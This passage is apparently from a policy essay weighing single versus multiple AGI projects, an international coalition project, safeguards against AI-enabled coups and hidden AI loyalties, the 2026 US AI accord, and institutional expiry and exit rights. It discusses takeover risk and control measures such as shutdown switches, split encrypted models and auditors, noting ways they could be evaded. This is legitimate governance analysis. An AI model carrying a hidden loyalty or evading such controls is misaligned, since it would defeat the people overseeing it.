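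Defensive technology works less well when one failure anywhere would kill everyone. Some research also helps both attackers and defenders. For example, scientists who learn how a virus evades immunity could use that knowledge to make a vaccine or a weapon. Easy defence also protects tyrannies from their neighbours, so defensive technology does most for freedom when individuals and towns can use it, not only states.

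### One national AI project

Many proposals for central control concern AI. Companies that fear losing a race have reason to skip safety work, whereas a project with no close rival could pause for months at the most dangerous stage. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks that plans for a single leader or a single project could allow such a pause, but he sees a strong risk that they would create one extremely powerful organisation and so make autocracy more likely.

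That organisation might not need to seize power. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough. A country could therefore start a research programme for safety reasons and create a world authority without a treaty or a vote.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western AGI projects merged into one. Western companies would race each other less. But China might speed up in response, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. The merger would also end useful competition, in which companies examine each other's systems and try to appear safer.

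Having several projects instead of one could strengthen or weaken security. Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of losing their most advanced system to thieves. The chance that thieves get at least one is 41%. A single project would be safer even if its fame attracted more serious attacks and tripled its risk to 30%. The difference matters a great deal if one stolen system would let terrorists design pathogens. But if governments made every company improve its security, so that each of the five risks fell to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%, and five projects would be safer than a single project with a 30% risk.

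The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose abuses. It would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones, and it would work closely with one president. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Forethought points out that these would be policies. A monopoly could stop sharing its products whenever it liked, while a company with rivals has to share them to survive. Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain.

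Some of the checks are worth having anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors and a monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends a plan for dealing with an attempt to seize power from inside the project. These measures could stop an ambitious manager, but they would be much less useful against a head of government who could dismiss the auditors and rewrite the plan.

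A fairly small increase in the risk of tyranny could cancel the gain in safety from concentrating AI development in a single project. Suppose that several well-regulated developers would leave a 10% chance of AI takeover and, if humanity avoided that, a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship. If both outcomes are worthless, humanity would have an 87.3% chance of a worthwhile future. A single project that cut the takeover risk to 8% would be better only if the risk of dictatorship, again assuming no takeover, stayed below about 5.1%.

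### One project shared between countries

MacAskill thinks the most promising plans for a single leader would spread power in one of three ways. One country could lead but divide power among several companies with strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies could lead together, or the whole world could run a single project. He develops the coalition version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and tentatively prefers it to the other feasible options. His concerns include slow, bureaucratic decision-making and a greater concentration of power than there would be with well-regulated companies.

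The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept the project's rules, and countries or companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. The most important decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

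MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely than one country to become authoritarian, because each member fears the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be only about 0.1%. But with 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone, so the chance that a leader who wanted to be a dictator controlled those decisions would still be 10%.

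The two-thirds rule could also be weaker than it looks. Companies may own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The only real check would then be the founders' consent, which would still be meaningful because any four of the nine could block a decision.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the computing centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the AI and divide it among the founding members, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed.

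These safeguards are strongest before the project succeeds. Once the AI is running, someone who controls the machines may be able to copy it or disable the switches. Half of the machines would be in the United States, with American soldiers nearby.

Countries outside the coalition would have less protection. Members would ban advanced AI training outside the project, and countries that broke its rules would lose all AI-related trade. Non-members that complied would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. If the project became a world government, however, it would rule most people without ever having asked for their consent.

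### Several developers under common rules

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The people in charge could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions. Someone could build in a loyalty that nobody else could detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that were extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

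The safeguards, as Forethought summarises them, begin with rules that AI systems must obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test their systems for hidden loyalties, and security measures would limit what even senior executives could do with them. Several branches of government would oversee the most powerful systems, and the armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier.

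Using several suppliers makes an army more likely to own at least one disloyal system. If each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its product, that likelihood is 14% with three suppliers, compared with 5% with one. But the chance that most of the army's systems are disloyal is only about 0.7% with three. Dividing the orders is therefore worthwhile if the loyal systems can defeat the disloyal ones and no single person can corrupt all three suppliers. The second condition might not hold if a president appoints the regulators and signs the contracts.

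A forum post, *ai centralization and the one ring*, also argues that several projects would relieve much of the worry about one dominant organisation. But competition brings back the race to develop AI. Common safety tests could slow all the companies equally, so that none lost ground by being careful, but only if foreign rivals faced similar tests.

MacAskill is fairly hopeful about agreements between countries to slow down. He argues that leaders already at the top have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months. The United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and China could check that it kept the promise before doing the same. Inspectors would need to count power stations or chips, which would give them much less power than running the world's only AI project. Software improvements are far harder to count, and he thinks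 they alone could make AI massively more capable.

In 2025, Buterin proposed a different way to halt AI computing. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed permission every week. Each renewal would apply to every such chip in the world, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured user from a halt. A country that secretly removed the locks from its chips would still have a dangerous advantage during a halt.

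### Who gained power in 2026

The steps the United States took in late 2026 are closer to common rules than to a single project, though the rules are still mostly voluntary. AI companies had asked for more in September, when, according to *Incumbent Advantage* in the newsletter AI Central, the head of Anthropic called for slower development and for placing outside evaluators in the companies, and OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

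On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee it all. The government does not choose the auditors, and the companies will meet to set the standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

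The accord therefore takes almost no power away from the companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the accord imposes no legal obligations on them and leaves their commercial incentives unchanged. Its author, whose team negotiated enforceable security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment, notes that the text describes what companies "should" do, and that their only firm commitment is to meet regularly.

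AI Central warns that the accord could concentrate power later if its measures eventually become law, a possibility that Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* also reports. The signatories would already comply with the rules they had written, while smaller rivals would have to pay for new auditors and committees. AI Central adds that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has called the companies' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors. The warning is fair for a law that applied to everyone, but weaker for one limited to the most advanced models, because an auditor costs very little compared with training such a model.

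The executive branch has since taken a larger role. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) says the force has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering whether to make companies report incidents. Mandatory reporting is a narrow measure that would help governments notice danger early. If the reports went only to an intelligence chief, however, the president would know far more than Congress or the public about what AI could do.

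In November the Department of Justice announced its own task force to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it could also let an administration protect friendly companies and threaten others. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress will start investigating the companies, which would put some of the oversight outside the president's control.

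### Laws and institutions that expire

Founders who fear that a protective institution will outlive its purpose can give it an end date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law therefore naturally expires after 19 years. He had worked out from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by the end of that period. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should similarly end after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. The limit could also be an amount of computation, because AI might bring centuries of change within a few calendar years.

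Renewal can become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An expiry date is also useless if nobody can make the rulers obey it. Suppose opponents have a 20% chance of ending a bad regime each time it comes up for renewal. With a renewal every 20 years, the regime has a 33% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But a regime could reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" under a constitution that looks democratic. If it uses each term to halve its opponents' chances at the next renewal, it has about a 65% chance of lasting forever, even if it holds every vote on time.

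Madison had a different objection, fearing that a government that expired unless people renewed it might leave a dangerous gap. If the government protects humanity from bioweapons, the gap could be fatal, and its leaders could use fear of one to win every renewal. Its founders could reduce the pressure to renew it by arranging for a separate body to continue the laboratory inspections if the government expired.

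Expiry dates also suit measures that grant powers better than those that impose restrictions. MacAskill suggests that new laws could forbid countries from claiming resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. If that ban had an expiry date, the country with the best spacecraft would have a strong incentive to wait for it to end instead of seeking agreement.

### What Intelsat achieved

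Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is a successful example of a temporary arrangement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

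The United States got its way on Intelsat's early technical choices, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. In exchange, it had promised to negotiate permanent terms later, and those talks began that year. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. A dominant country accepted a temporary advantage and then gave it up, although its negotiators had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

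This was easier than it would be with AI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members could anticipate bargaining from a stronger position later. The United States also wanted goodwill in the Cold War and needed other countries to accept ground stations. If AI can improve itself, the leader's advantage may grow instead, and the leader may need nothing from its partners by the second negotiation.

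Intelsat also faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, which took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. MacAskill's AI project, by contrast, would ban comparable rivals.

His draft treaty commits its members to permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI brings decades of change in a single year, as Finnveden and colleagues think it might, five years is much too long. It would be safer to settle the permanent terms, or at least a limit on the largest member's votes, before anyone builds AGI.

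### Divided powers, narrow mandates and the right to leave

Dividing an institution's powers prevents any single official or country from misusing all of them. This protection fails when one faction controls every part, or when one part surrenders its powers, as the German parliament did in 1933 when it voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Division can also cause deadlock in an emergency. Founders can limit this by requiring many signatures for an irreversible step and only a few for a pause. That rule works well for training an AI but badly for a defence that has to run all the time, because anyone who can switch the defence off can use that threat to coerce everyone else.

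A narrow mandate limits what an institution may do, but it can be widened later. Singapore's government told citizens that it would use data from its Covid tracing system only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted this to serious crimes, which was still more than people had originally agreed to. Limits built into the equipment are more dependable than promises about its use. A later government could not use a machine that checks DNA orders to listen to conversations, but it could use a network of wearable cameras and microphones for almost any purpose.

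The right to leave a world government gives member countries a way to resist when the other limits on it fail. The government would have to keep them reasonably satisfied, and countries that left could show the others a different way to live. But if even one country leaves, the protection against dangerous weapons can fail. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill everyone, the remaining members could not safely let a country leave and develop it.

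A union of countries could let a member leave every common institution except the inspection of dangerous laboratories, which everyone's survival would require. The departing country could then choose its own laws, schools and religion. The remaining members would still need enough force to carry out inspections in a country that refused them. Letting countries leave would do little for their citizens unless people could also emigrate, since a government that left the union could lock in its own values at home.
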